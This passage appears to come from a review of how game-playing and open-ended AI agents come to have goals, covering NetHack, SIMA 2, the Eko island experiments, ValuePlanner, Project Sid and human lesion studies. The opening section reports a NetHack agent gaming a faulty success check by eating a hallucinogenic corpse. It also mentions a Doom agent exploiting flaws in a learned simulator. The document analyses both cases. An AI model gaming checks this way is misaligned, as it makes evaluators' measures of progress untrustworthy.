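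The researchers found that the player did this while almost never leaving the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed it and ate the corpse. A hallucinating hero in NetHack sees each monster as a random, constantly changing creature. The player then found another monster and stayed near it without attacking, even if the monster attacked first. If the hero lived long enough and was still hallucinating, the monster would eventually look like the Oracle. The environment checked for success using the nearby character's appearance, so it recorded that the player had found the Oracle.

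People, not Llama 2, had written the faulty check. But a player trained on the Oracle reward alone did not discover the loophole, probably because it would have had to complete the whole sequence by luck before earning anything. Motif's reward taught the player to fight and survive, which made the sequence possible. It may also have helped more directly, since the highest-valued messages included several about killing monsters and two that offered the hero a corpse to eat. The researchers call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can each lead to acceptable behaviour alone but to unwanted behaviour when combined.

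Dharna and colleagues conclude that an environment may have loopholes even if earlier agents did not find any. A more capable agent reaches rarer parts of the game, which may contain mistakes that nobody has noticed.

The episode also shows a limit of goals based on a language model's judgments of progress. Llama 2 compared single messages without seeing the games they came from. Killing and eating a monster usually helps a NetHack player, but the reward could not reflect that in these games the meal led only to a hallucination. A person watching the whole game would have noticed that the player had not gone anywhere. The player could earn Motif's reward through events that usually accompany progress without making any progress.

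In a further test, the researchers changed the check so that success counted only if the hero was not hallucinating. The player still found the real Oracle in some games, though less often than it had found the false one. In another test, they kept the faulty check but reworded the prompt for Llama 2, asking it to comment on uncertainty and replacing "descriptions" with "messages". The meaning was almost the same, but with the resulting reward the player went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference when the task was to maximise the score. It would have been very hard to predict from the wording which prompt would lead to cheating.

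### SIMA 2: Gemini sets the task and scores the attempt

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind agent that plays commercial games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The agent is a small Gemini model trained further in three research environments and seven games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3. Most of the data for this training came from people. In some sessions, one person gave instructions while another carried them out. Contractors also explored the games and suggested tasks for a later round of reinforcement learning.

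At this stage, people supplied SIMA 2's goals. In the games it had trained on, it achieved them about twice as often as its predecessor and nearly as often as experienced players. Two Gemini models without the game training completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of the automatically scored tasks, so general knowledge of games was not enough.

SIMA 2 was less reliable in games it had never seen, and the team wanted it to improve there without more human demonstrations. In the self-improvement stage, a Gemini model sets the tasks. It observes the game and gives the agent an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from its current position. Another Gemini model watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts and starts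 another round.

The team first tested this method without the task setter. They used a fixed list of tasks in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. The tasks included picking up sticks, going to the rain collector and extinguishing the campfire. The original agent scored at least 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds, the agent scored at least 50 on all of them, and its average was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

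The comparison with people favours the agent, because the model that scored both had also supplied the agent's training signal. Over many rounds, the agent could learn what earned high scores from that model, such as avoiding unnecessary actions, an opportunity the human players did not have.

In the full version, the task setter chose the tasks, but the team told it to focus on skills that help a player advance in the game, such as gathering, crafting, building and using menus. It also received the agent's results and could return to skills the agent was weak at. ASKA's crafting menu was unlike those in the training games, and the agent could not use it well at first. The task setter kept assigning crafting tasks until the agent learned to use the menu.

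To test the result, people guided the agent through ASKA's technology tree with instructions. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This is better evidence of improvement than the scores, because the game's rules, not a judge, determine whether a shelter gets built. But people chose the goals in this test, so it measured what the agent had learned from the task setter's choices, not whether another set of tasks would have taught it more.

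The SIMA Team writes that the agent "could continue to invent and learn new tasks endlessly". In the experiments, however, a separate model invented the tasks. Even if the task setter, player and judge count as one agent, its preference for advancing in ASKA comes from the team's instructions.

### Training in generated worlds

The team also trained SIMA 2 in worlds made by Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that turns a text description or an image into a scene that a player can explore. Genie 3 is a neural network that generates what the player would see after each action. It keeps no inventory or list of objects for code to check, so the judge has to rely on the video. OMNI-EPIC's worlds, by contrast, are programs with explicit rules, so their code can check whether a robot has crossed a bridge.

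The researchers trained SIMA 2 in city scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and kept natural scenes for testing, with tasks such as walking to a red mushroom. SIMA 2 improved on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. Nearly all the tasks involved finding the way to something, so the results provide little evidence about crafting or building in such worlds. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

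An agent that trains in a generated world may learn to exploit the generator's mistakes. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to avoid fireballs in the shooting game Doom, using only a neural network's imitation of the game. In some runs, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting, and it could make a fireball disappear as it began to form. These tricks worked only in the imitation, so an agent that relied on them would fail in the real game.

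SIMA 2 may be less exposed to this problem because it receives only the picture, whereas Ha and Schmidhuber's player had access to the internal states of the network that generated its world. But Genie 3 generated both the city and nature scenes, so an agent that learned to exploit a general flaw in it could improve in both. Dreamer 4 also practised inside a learned model, and Hafner and colleagues then tested it in the real Minecraft. A similar test for SIMA 2 would be to train it in Genie 3 and measure its progress in an ordinary game.

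### Where human taste enters

People's ideas about what is worth doing can reach these systems through the language model's training text, through the prompt, or through a filter that rejects some tasks or attempts. *Motif* includes experiments that help to separate the effects of the first two. In one, the researchers removed the prompt's sentence about maximising the score and gave Llama 2 no hints about good play, so its judgement of what a NetHack player should want had to come from its training. The resulting player still did well, although its score was considerably higher when the prompt included the sentence.

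This depends on the language model having been trained on text about the game. When the researchers prompted another model, FLAN-T5 XXL, about NetHack, its output described the game as a first-person shooter, so preferences from that model would probably have been useless.

A single sentence in the prompt could also change what the player pursued. The researchers compared three such sentences with the prompt that contained no hints:

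| Llama 2 told to prefer players that | Change in the player's behaviour |
|---|---|
| collect gold | 106% more gold |
| go down the dungeon | 17% more descents |
| fight | 150% more kills |

Under the standard prompt, Llama 2 rated messages about harming pets among the lowest. The instruction to fight overrode this preference, and the reward began to favour attacking the hero's own pet.

In Crafter and BabyAI, OMNI relied heavily on the prompt, which included worked examples of what to consider boring. In the kitchen, GPT-4's interpretation of "interestingly different" depended mostly on its training. OMNI-EPIC adds a filter, but the filter is another language model with its own prompt, so its judgments also depend on prompting and training.

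SIMA 2's judge is the only one of these filters that its designers adjusted to match new human judgements. People compared pairs of videos from a small set by how well the player had carried out a task, and the team revised the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with people's choices. Nobody judged which tasks were more worth doing, so the system relied for that on Gemini and the instruction to advance in the game.

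## Agents given values, roles or no task at all

SIMA 2's designers told its task setter to look for skills that help a player advance, and Voyager's prompt began with an ultimate goal. In some recent experiments, researchers leave out such instructions. They give a language model agent a character, a set of values or nothing at all, and record what it does. If the agent then builds a tower, it may have chosen to, but the tower could also result from the text describing its character, from habits the model acquired in training, or from its scaffold, the ordinary program that prompts the model and carries out its actions.

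### An island with no objective

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Eko that lives on a simulated island. The researchers built the island for the experiment, so no model had seen it in training. It has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of various heights, the tallest called the Spire. Eko can walk, stop, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. It receives a list of everything on the island, with positions, sizes and colours, instead of a picture. There is no score and no way to win. New cubes appear when the rock hits with enough force, a rule the researchers left for the agents to discover.

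Eko is a coding assistant with a few additions. In the main experiment, 13 copies of Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, each spent 30 hours alone on an identical island. Every hour, the scaffold restored the island to its starting state and cleared the conversation from the model's context. Only a folder of files survived, with one file for events and another for knowledge and techniques. The agent could also add its own notes and programs to the folder.

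The researchers did not tell Eko to generate tasks, create, experiment or play, and the first message of each session was "Begin". But the system prompt described Eko as a being living in its world and told it to adopt the persona in a file called SOUL.md. That file includes the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." It also describes Eko as loving exploration, hating to act blindly and having strong opinions. The file describes a character rather than a goal, but an agent playing a character who is easily bored has a reason to keep changing what it does.

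The knowledge file also came with instructions for the agent to separate what it had verified from what it suspected, and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. An agent that follows them will tend to run experiments, even though nobody asked it to.

Whenever the model ended its turn, the scaffold also sent an automatic message that asked it not to stop and added, "Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Cloos and colleagues found that without the hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Someone who watched only the island might think an agent had stayed interested for 30 hours, when a program had repeatedly restarted it.

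### What the agents did

The agents stacked cubes, climbed, laid out patterns on the ground, tested the island's physics and invented simple sports. Eight of the 13 reached the top of the Spire. Agent 9 spelled "EKO" in cubes and set up ten of them as bowling pins for the rock. After accidentally throwing the ring into the sea, it built a heart as a memorial. In the second half of its run, it settled into laying out a different pattern every hour, ending with constellations. Between activities it sometimes rested, answering each automatic message with a single full stop.

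The agents also judged their own success, sometimes strictly. Agent 10 celebrated 50 cycles of juggling, then checked the timings and realised it had been picking the cube up again before the cube had flown anywhere. It cancelled the record and tried again under tighter rules.

Cloos and colleagues compare this behaviour with accounts of play in animals and people. They look for four signs of play and find all of them: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and activity pursued for its own sake. They leave open whether the agent enjoys anything. A language model judge compared runs from three Claude models and gave Opus 4.7 about five times the score of the smaller Haiku 4.5 on each sign. The score adds up all the episodes in a run, so a model can score higher by doing more as well as by playing better.

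Agent 12's run shows why it is risky to infer an agent's tastes from its behaviour. In each of 25 consecutive sessions, it read its list of earlier figures and drew a new one on the ground, such as a sailboat to go with an earlier anchor. It never climbed a platform. Its knowledge file contained a "verified" statement that jumping lifts Eko by only about two centimetres, followed by advice not to waste time on climbing. Other agents regularly climbed by jumping while moving. Because Agent 12 wrongly believed that it could not climb, its run does not show whether it would have preferred drawing to climbing if it had known that both were possible.

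### Testing whether the time on the island mattered

The researchers tested whether the agents had learned anything by giving them goals they had not been preparing for. Each agent had one hour per goal on a fresh copy of the island. The comparison group was 13 agents with the same model and prompts but empty memory files.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
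| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | more than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | about the same | about the same |

The model's weights were the same in both groups, so the difference must come from the files. To confirm this, the researchers erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's files and compared the edited agent with the original over five runs of each goal. Agent 2's files described how to make cubes with the rock. Without that knowledge, its average fell from six towers to two, which is as many five-block towers as the island's 12 starting cubes allow. Its scores on the other three goals stayed the same.

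Other edits showed that memories could hurt performance. Agent 7 had written that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers removed this false belief. Agent 1 had learned that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher. After the researchers erased this, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire in the separate test, probably because it went back to carrying them. The researchers had not known about the mid-jump effect, which GPT-5.5 had added while writing the island's code.

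These tests are good evidence that the agents learned, and they show where the learning was stored. They are much weaker evidence that letting the agents choose their own activities helped, because the comparison group had spent no time on the island. A better control would be agents that spent 30 hours on assigned activities, such as those on another agent's list.

Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples cannot fully explain the agents' behaviour, since the island was new and the agents acquired knowledge there. This is convincing for the facts the agents discovered, but less so for their goals. Bowling, Orion and a Christmas tree of cubes are familiar from human writing, so an agent could have got the idea for a goal from its training and learned on the island only how to achieve it.

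### Removing the persona and changing the model

The researchers also ran five Claude agents without SOUL.md, using a short prompt that gave little more than the location of the workspace and how to reach the island. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. However, these agents still had the memory files and their instructions, along with the rest of the scaffold.

They then kept the full persona and changed the model. Five agents used GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex, and five used Kimi K2.6 with Kimi Code. Both groups did far fewer kinds of things than the Claude agents. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, none of the Kimi agents laid out a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more of their time than the Claude agents resting or editing their files.

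The persona text was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a varied life on the island. The models' training probably accounts for most of the difference, although each coding assistant also has its own built-in prompt and tools. Eko differs from the agents in earlier sections because no formula or instruction ranks its possible activities. The designers supplied the objects and the six actions, but the model picked each activity, based mostly on preferences left by training, and decided whether it had succeeded.

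### Making task generation a separate step

Nachkov and colleagues describe an agent whose scaffold, unlike Eko's, requires the model to write down a task before acting. A short system message reminds it to do so. That the agent sets itself tasks is therefore not evidence of its inclinations, though the content of the tasks might be.

The system prompt also encouraged the agent to be curious and explore its files, which the researchers call "programmed curiosity". The agent often got stuck rereading the same files, but without this encouragement it did not look through them at all. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it adjusted its next task sensibly but did not save the request, so the effect soon disappeared. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to record each task, its action and the outcome. Agent 12's list of drawings served the same purpose on the island.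 In both cases, some of what looks like a preference for novelty depends on having a good record of what has already been done.

Nachkov and colleagues attribute the agent's calculators and number checkers to patterns in its training data, where such exercises are common. The comparison with Eko cannot show whether a separate task step helps or hurts, because the two agents ran on very different models in very different environments.

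### Reading, projects and philosophy

Other researchers have left agents without a task in plainer surroundings, and many of those agents did very little. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models the working files of a public service, such as a hospital planning its staffing or a city dividing a budget. The files contained problems that an attentive employee would notice, including overdue reviews and gaps in the records. Only the agent could change the environment, so a new document could not be a reaction to an outside event.

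Three conditions used open-ended prompts, such as "Do what you want." The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs, but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. Across the whole experiment, agents spent 27% of all turns rereading files. When the researchers asked for a short summary of the files, agents produced something in 86% of runs, though they read the records in only half of them.

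The models differed greatly in how often they produced anything. Under the open-ended prompts, Gemma-3-12B never did, while Apertus-8B did in 90% of runs. Most of Apertus's output was filler, such as generic files with no facts from the records, so a high rate doesn't show good judgement about what needed doing. The models ranked similarly in an empty environment with no records (a correlation of 0.79), which suggests a general habit rather than a response to the hospital or the budget. It made almost no difference when the open-ended prompts were replaced with one that told the agents to look at the files and see what needed doing.

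The agent wrote that it needed an instruction in about a third of the open-ended runs, compared with only 1.2% of runs in the empty environment. In a workplace, models trained as assistants apparently often assumed that a task had been left out. The models could also end a run themselves, which Eko could not. Most of the ten models were small or dated from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are probably a poor guide to the strongest agents of late 2026.

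Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, found more activity, but he had asked for it in the prompt. He told six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted, but also that they were agents for "continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, with a memory store and a way to message a human operator. The notes a model wrote at the end of one cycle became its input for the next.

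In all six runs with GPT-5 and o3, the agents took on projects. One o3 agent began with ant colonies, invented an algorithm in which simulated ants leave repellent trails, and wrote a program to test it, though it had no means of running the program. In all three runs with Claude Opus 4.1, the agents turned to philosophy about their own nature. Other agents ran experiments on themselves. For example, one Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong. Grok 4 was the only model whose three runs fell into three different groups.

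Szeider concludes that these tendencies belong to the models and probably reflect their training. Three runs per model is a small sample, though, and his settings made the models' output close to deterministic, so some of the consistency between runs was to be expected. The environment also encouraged reflection. Unlike Eko, which had cubes to work with, these agents could only write notes and send messages, so they had few subjects at hand besides themselves.

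The available tools also influence how much models differ. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) told 20 models they had some free time. When the models could only write, their essays were similar in style and topic. When they could run commands and search the web, their choices diverged.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether free writing reflects a lasting preference. They had a language model compose questions that would lead to text like what the models had written freely. They paired these "leisure" questions with real ones from Quora, and the models had to answer whichever question they picked. Nearly all of the models strongly preferred the leisure questions to every kind of human question. This suggests that the free essays were more than a reaction to one unusual prompt. But the models also preferred well-written questions in general, so the quality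 of the language model's writing may explain part of the result.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared 1,718 tasks proposed by people and by a GPT model. The model proposed fewer social or physical tasks and more abstract ones, such as writing and music. *Mind the Gap* attributes this partly to the model having no body and no human motives, such as the wish for company. Raters nonetheless found the model's tasks more fun and more novel.

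Copies of one model can come to behave differently over longer periods. *OpenLife* (2026) followed agents that ran for months and could talk to each other. At first their prompt described them as personal assistants and included the sentence "You have no independent goals". The agents rarely started anything on their own, and later changes made them more active, but the activity did not sustain itself. From early April to mid-May, however, each agent's unprompted writing became much easier to tell apart from the others', and it remained distinctive through June. They still sounded alike in conversation. The 13 Eko agents also diverged after an identical start. Accumulated memory could cause this even if the agents' underlying preferences were the same, since an agent with many notes about sailboats is likely to think of boats again.

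### Values instead of tasks

Another approach is to specify what an agent should care about and let it work out what to do. ValuePlanner, the agent in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, lives alone in a simulated house with 94 objects. Its designers adapted the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values to this setting. They dropped power, for example, because the agent has nobody to dominate. The seven values they settled on are bodily security, security of surroundings, hedonism, stimulation, achievement, stewardship (looking after the home) and enrichment (making ordinary activities more meaningful).

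A persona is a list of seven weights, one for each value. If wᵢ is the weight of value i, and ΔVᵢ,ₜ is how much step t advances that value, the total value gained over a day is

ΔV = Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢ ΔVᵢ,ₜ

Suppose cleaning the kitchen adds 5 to stewardship and playing a game adds 6 to hedonism. For an agent with weights of 0.9 for stewardship and 0.2 for hedonism, cleaning is worth 4.5 and the game 1.2. Swapping the weights makes cleaning worth 1.0 and the game 5.4.

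GPT-4.1 turns the weights into goals, using the agent's hunger and energy and a list of facts about the house. It proposes a series of subgoals, each describing a lasting state, such as a cup being full. In a second call, GPT-4.1 criticises the plan and suggests changes that would gain more value, for up to four rounds. A conventional planning program then finds the actions for each subgoal, or reports that it has found no plan. After each success, the language model can merge or reorder the remaining subgoals.

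The researchers used three scores. For cumulative value, GPT-5 rates each step of the agent's day from −10 to 10 on every value, giving less credit for repetition, and a program applies the weights. Agreement measures how closely the assigned ranking of values matches the one a language model infers from the agent's behaviour. It uses a weighted form of Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Seven values form 21 pairs, so without the weighting, a score of 0.81 would mean that 19 pairs were in the same order in both rankings. The third score, action diversity, is the number of different kinds of action the agent performed.

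They compared ValuePlanner with four other methods across five personas, each starting once rested and once exhausted:

| Method | Cumulative value | Agreement | Kinds of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (one subgoal at a time) | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.3 |
| Reflexion (repairs its plan after a failure) | 11.48 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve (one plan, no revision) | 11.80 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A (best of three plans) | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.1 |
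| ValuePlanner | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.1 |

ValuePlanner gained much more value than the others by finding more worthwhile things to do, but its behaviour matched its persona no better than ReAct's did. The value score is a sum, so it also favours an agent that fits more useful steps into its day. The criticism rounds appear to have helped, since the score was 12.42 without them. Letting the agent revise its plan along the way did not raise the score. With that feature switched off, the score was 18.30, and the difference was well within the variation between runs.

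Language models did the scoring, which is a possible weakness. The prompt for inferring an agent's values includes an instruction to ignore the table of weights, so the table may have been in the model's input. One study partly addresses this concern. Human participants who had not seen the weights watched 16 of the agent's days and ranked its values considerably better than chance. In another study, 13 people compared pairs of days, and their judgements correlated strongly with GPT-5's value scores.

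The prompts tell this agent to maximise its expected value gain under weights that it cannot change, so it has a fixed objective with seven parts and chooses only subgoals. An exhausted agent with a strong weight on achievement, for example, sensibly sleeps before it works. An observer who saw the agent tidy up instead of playing might say that it cares about order, which is true in a sense.

### Roles in a Minecraft village

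Before these experiments, the company Altera had announced in its technical report *Project Sid* (2024) that Minecraft agents could specialise in occupations nobody had assigned to them. In the main test, 30 agents spent 20 minutes in a village. All had the same personality, which included preferring to work alone and telling others what they were doing, and the same community goal, to survive together and create an efficient village. They became farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and most kept their roles.

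Every five to ten seconds, each agent received a prompt containing the community goal and a summary of what the others were doing, with instructions to choose a subgoal that served the community goal. The instructions were to keep the current subgoal unless the agent had none or had already achieved it, so the roles persisted partly because the agents followed this instruction. The prompt also included the words "Do NOT choose to be a builder", because the agents could not construct buildings. The agents began with memories of where to find farmland, a pasture, a forest and a cave full of ore, which suggest several of the occupations they took up.

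The roles were also partly a matter of interpretation. GPT-4o read five consecutive subgoals at a time and named the role that fitted them. It labelled one agent an engineer for repeatedly planning an automated farm, though the researchers concede that "farmer" would have been equally correct. Agents with different labels did behave differently. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, while guards made fences.

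The differences between the agents' roles depended on the agents noticing what others were doing, not only on the prompt. When the researchers removed the module that let agents track each other's intentions, their roles became more alike and stopped lasting. Which roles appeared still depended on the community goal. When the researchers changed it to creating a military society, scouts and strategists appeared, and when they changed it to creating an artistic village, curators and collectors did.

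*Project Sid* acknowledges that its agents lack robust innate drives, such as survival, curiosity and community. It adds that models trained on existing human knowledge cannot show how institutions such as democracy or money would first arise. The same limit applies to the agents' occupations, since GPT-4o's training data already included material about farmers and blacksmiths.

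## Where people's goals come from, and whether an agent's goals can be its own

People have the innate drives that the village agents in *Project Sid* lack, but a drive isn't yet a goal. Hunger makes a person want food, but something else determines whether they stop work to get it. It is also unclear why a goal that began as a drive should belong to a person any more than a goal that began as a prompt belongs to a program. Psychology and studies of brain damage offer evidence on how people select goals. Whether a choice can be an agent's own when a designer set the standard for making it is mostly a philosophical question, though some proposed answers include claims that experiments can test.

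### Emotion as an interruption

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser listed features of human thought that computer programs lacked, including its close connection with emotion and the fact that almost everything people do serves several motives at once. Herbert Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, granted that the programs of the time were single-minded and described what they would need in order to be less so.

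Simon assumed that the mind does only a few things at a time and works through a hierarchy of goals. To walk to the 1400 block of a street, for example, a person walks the length of a block, crosses an intersection, and repeats both until they arrive. Every step serves the goal at the top. Such a system needs ways to stop working on a subgoal, and Simon listed four:

- Achievement: the system has reached the subgoal.
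- Satisficing: the result is good enough, such as a chess move that wins at least a pawn.
- Impatience: the time is up, and the system may take the best option so far.
- Discouragement: the system has tried a set of methods and they have all failed.

This system can already handle several goals without anything resembling emotion. It can queue them, so a person who gets hungry finishes a letter before eating. It can also test a plan against several criteria at once. Simon's example is a gentleman who wants roast beef, but only if he has obtained it legally and can eat it with a knife and fork, dressed for dinner. Being dressed for dinner could be called his goal just as well as eating the beef, at least when asking what would make him stop.

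Queues fail when a goal has a deadline, so Simon added an interrupt system, which he connected with much of what people call emotion. Part of the mind must watch for urgent needs while the rest works, and it must be able to stop the current activity, either for good or until the need has passed. Interrupts can be triggered by sudden events such as loud noises, by bodily needs, and by alarming memories. The drive behind a bodily need grows with each hour of deprivation and interrupts once it crosses a threshold.

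Practice reduces these interruptions. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while an experienced cyclist can ride and talk. If an alarm is too persistent, it keeps interrupting the person's response to it, and they never manage an organised one. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) later developed these ideas into a theory that emotions arise from interruptions and conflicts among goals.

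Simon's theory explains well why one goal displaces another at a given moment. It doesn't explain why a person has those goals, or why someone with no urgent needs would rather build a cathedral than plant a garden. It also makes no use of feelings, which Simon assumed to be a result of bodily arousal. Nobody supposes that the NetHack bot AutoAscend feels afraid, though it has an interrupt system much like the one he described, which makes it stop exploring to fight and stop fighting to heal.

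### Good test scores and failed errands

If emotion or some other faculty helps people manage their goals, damage to it might leave a person intelligent but unable to run their own life. Eslinger and Damasio described such a patient, known as EVR, in 1985. Loring and Meador retell his history in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (2006). He was a successful accountant of 35 when doctors found a large tumour pressing on both frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it, but he still had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain.

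EVR went back to work after three months. He soon left to form a building partnership with a former colleague who had lost his job. EVR lost all his savings. Several employers then dismissed him, mostly for lateness and disorganisation. His marriage ended, and so did his next one. Some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair. He compared brands, prices and methods of purchase in depth before buying even small items. He refused to throw out dead houseplants or his five broken television sets.

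Two years after the operation, his verbal IQ was 120, his performance IQ was 108 (the average is 100), and his score on a standard memory scale was 140. He also did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which involves working out an unstated sorting rule and noticing when it changes. He gave sensible answers to questions about social and ethical dilemmas. Eslinger and Damasio concluded that he still knew the normal patterns of social behaviour, but that "real life situations failed to evoke them".

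EVR had goals, such as starting a luxury travel business that would drive wealthy people around the country in a motor home. He seems to have had more trouble with abandoning bad plans and with what Simon called satisficing, since no purchase was ever good enough to end his search. His case is the closest this research comes to testing how someone chooses goals, but he was only one patient, and his history has no experimental controls.

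In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, Shallice and Burgess (1991) found a way to measure a similar problem. They studied three people whose head injuries had damaged the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on tests meant to detect frontal damage. The researchers then gave them two sets of simple tasks and left them to organise their own time.

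One was the Six Elements Test. *The Behavioral and Cognitive Executive Disorders of Stroke* describes a version in which a person has limited time to work on two sets each of picture naming, arithmetic and dictation. The score depends on how many of the six sets they attempt within the rules, so spending too long on any one is a mistake.

The other was the Multiple Errands Test, held in a shopping precinct. Strokengine's *Multiple Errands Test (MET)* lists the eight errands. Six were as simple as buying a brown loaf. The seventh was to be at a certain place 15 minutes after the start, and the eighth was to find out four facts, including the price of a pound of tomatoes and the coldest place in Britain the day before. Participants could do the errands in any order, but they had to spend little money and could enter a shop only to buy something.

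All three patients had severe difficulty with both tests, typically because they spent too long on individual tasks. A card-sorting test presents one problem at a time and the examiner responds to each move, whereas on a shopping street a person must decide without prompting when to leave the baker's and look for tomatoes. But the patients were managing errands that the researchers had written, so the tests cannot show how well they would have chosen their own goals.

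### Emotion or planning?

Shallice and Burgess believed they could rule out poor memory and poor motivation as causes. They thought the patients formed an intention but could not bring it back to mind after a delay unless something around them signalled it. A patient might fully intend to be at the meeting place in 15 minutes and never think of it again.

Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis gives emotion a larger role. It holds that the body's emotional reactions mark some options as promising and others as dangerous before a person has reasoned about them. Without these reactions, every option looks equally worth considering. This would explain EVR's endless comparisons in shops, and perhaps why he made a bad investment without alarm.

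Tranel and colleagues (2007), in *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, gave versions of both open-ended tests to a larger group. They compared people with damage to the region affected in EVR with three other groups, and used a shopping mall for the errands:

| Group | People | Tasks attempted (Six Elements) | Errors (errands) |
|---|---|---|---|
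| Ventromedial damage | 9 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| Other prefrontal damage | 8 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Damage elsewhere in the brain | 17 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| No damage | 20 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

The differences on the Six Elements Test could easily have arisen by chance. In the mall, the ventromedial group made significantly more errors than people with no brain damage and people with damage outside the prefrontal region. It did no worse than the other patients on conventional tests, including card sorting. Tranel and colleagues conclude that managing everyday life depends on the ventromedial region, and they cite earlier work that attributed much of such patients' trouble to emotional disturbances. But they report no significant difference in errors between the ventromedial group and the group with other prefrontal damage, so the evidence for that region in particular is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

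Counting errors also does not show what caused them. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies, objects that Tranel and colleagues do not say why the patients failed, for example whether they became distracted. It also describes LG, a 56-year-old man with ventromedial damage who tried to walk from the centre of his home town to his workplace. He set off correctly, then turned towards a place where he had worked for 25 years. When he arrived, he could say where he should have been, and frequent reminders of the goal solved the problem. LG had the kind of damage emphasised in the emotional account, but his failure looks like the lapsed intentions that Shallice and Burgess described.

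The patients are also hard to compare. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) list Shallice and Burgess's patients among cases of ventromedial damage, while Tranel and colleagues say the original descriptions leave this unclear. Ventromedial damage doesn't make every decision worse. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, which compared 17 patients with 33 healthy people, reports more rational choices after such damage.

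Responding to an outside demand may be a different ability from deciding to switch tasks without one, although Simon's theory might lead one to combine them. In *Resistance to the impact of interruptions during multitasking*, Law, Logie and colleagues (2004) gave people ten minutes to divide among four tasks, such as threading beads and building with bricks. The experimenter interrupted twice with an unexpected extra task that lasted one minute. Seven patients with planning problems did worse overall than 14 healthy people, but the interruptions did not make either group worse. This suggests that the two abilities are separate, but with only seven patients, the study could have missed an effect.

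Law and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which occasional tones helped ten brain-injured patients manage several tasks. The experimenters had told the patients to treat each tone as a reminder to think about their overall goals. The tones might not have helped as much without this instruction, and the patients did not spontaneously use them as a signal to switch tasks.

The planning account therefore explains the errands better, while the emotional account is more helpful in explaining EVR's inability to settle for a good option. The two accounts may also overlap. In a healthy person, a slight worry about an unfinished errand could bring the intention back to mind. The worry would then be an interruption in Simon's sense, but one that comes from memory.

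Some patients appear to take their goals from their surroundings. Loring and Meador recount how the neurologist François Lhermitte took two people with frontal damage into a room with a buffet and about 20 guests. The man, an engineer, helped himself to food and orange juice. The woman, a former domestic servant, arranged the glasses and offered to serve Lhermitte. When Lhermitte quietly said "museum" in an apartment, the man began to study the paintings on the walls. Both patients thought they had acted of their own accord. So even in people, the feeling of having chosen a goal is poor evidence of where it came from.

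### Which of these abilities a game requires

Games differ in how much they require these abilities. NetHack players must constantly interrupt what they are doing, because hunger and monsters have to be dealt with in time and death ends the game. Voyager's version of Minecraft hardly requires this, since an agent that dies comes back nearby with all its belongings. XLand's players never get hungry, but they may still have to change plans if a co-player runs off with a sphere.

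Ranking different kinds of goals is harder in Minecraft than in NetHack. A NetHack player choosing between food, armour and a deeper level can compare them by how much each improves the chance of winning, though this may be impossible to calculate. Minecraft's rules provide no common measure for comparing building a cathedral with crossing a desert, so the player or, as in most of the experiments, a designer has to supply one.

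Game-playing agents also give up on goals in ways that match Simon's list. Voyager drops a task after four failed attempts, which is discouragement. The NetHack competition entries that quit once they reached a certain score were satisficing, and an XLand game that stops after 900 steps imposes a kind of impatience from outside. An agent guided by learning progress shows a more gradual form of discouragement, since it stops favouring a goal when practice no longer changes its results. In all these cases, the agent gives up a subgoal or an attempt, but it cannot decide that high scores or new items were never worth having.

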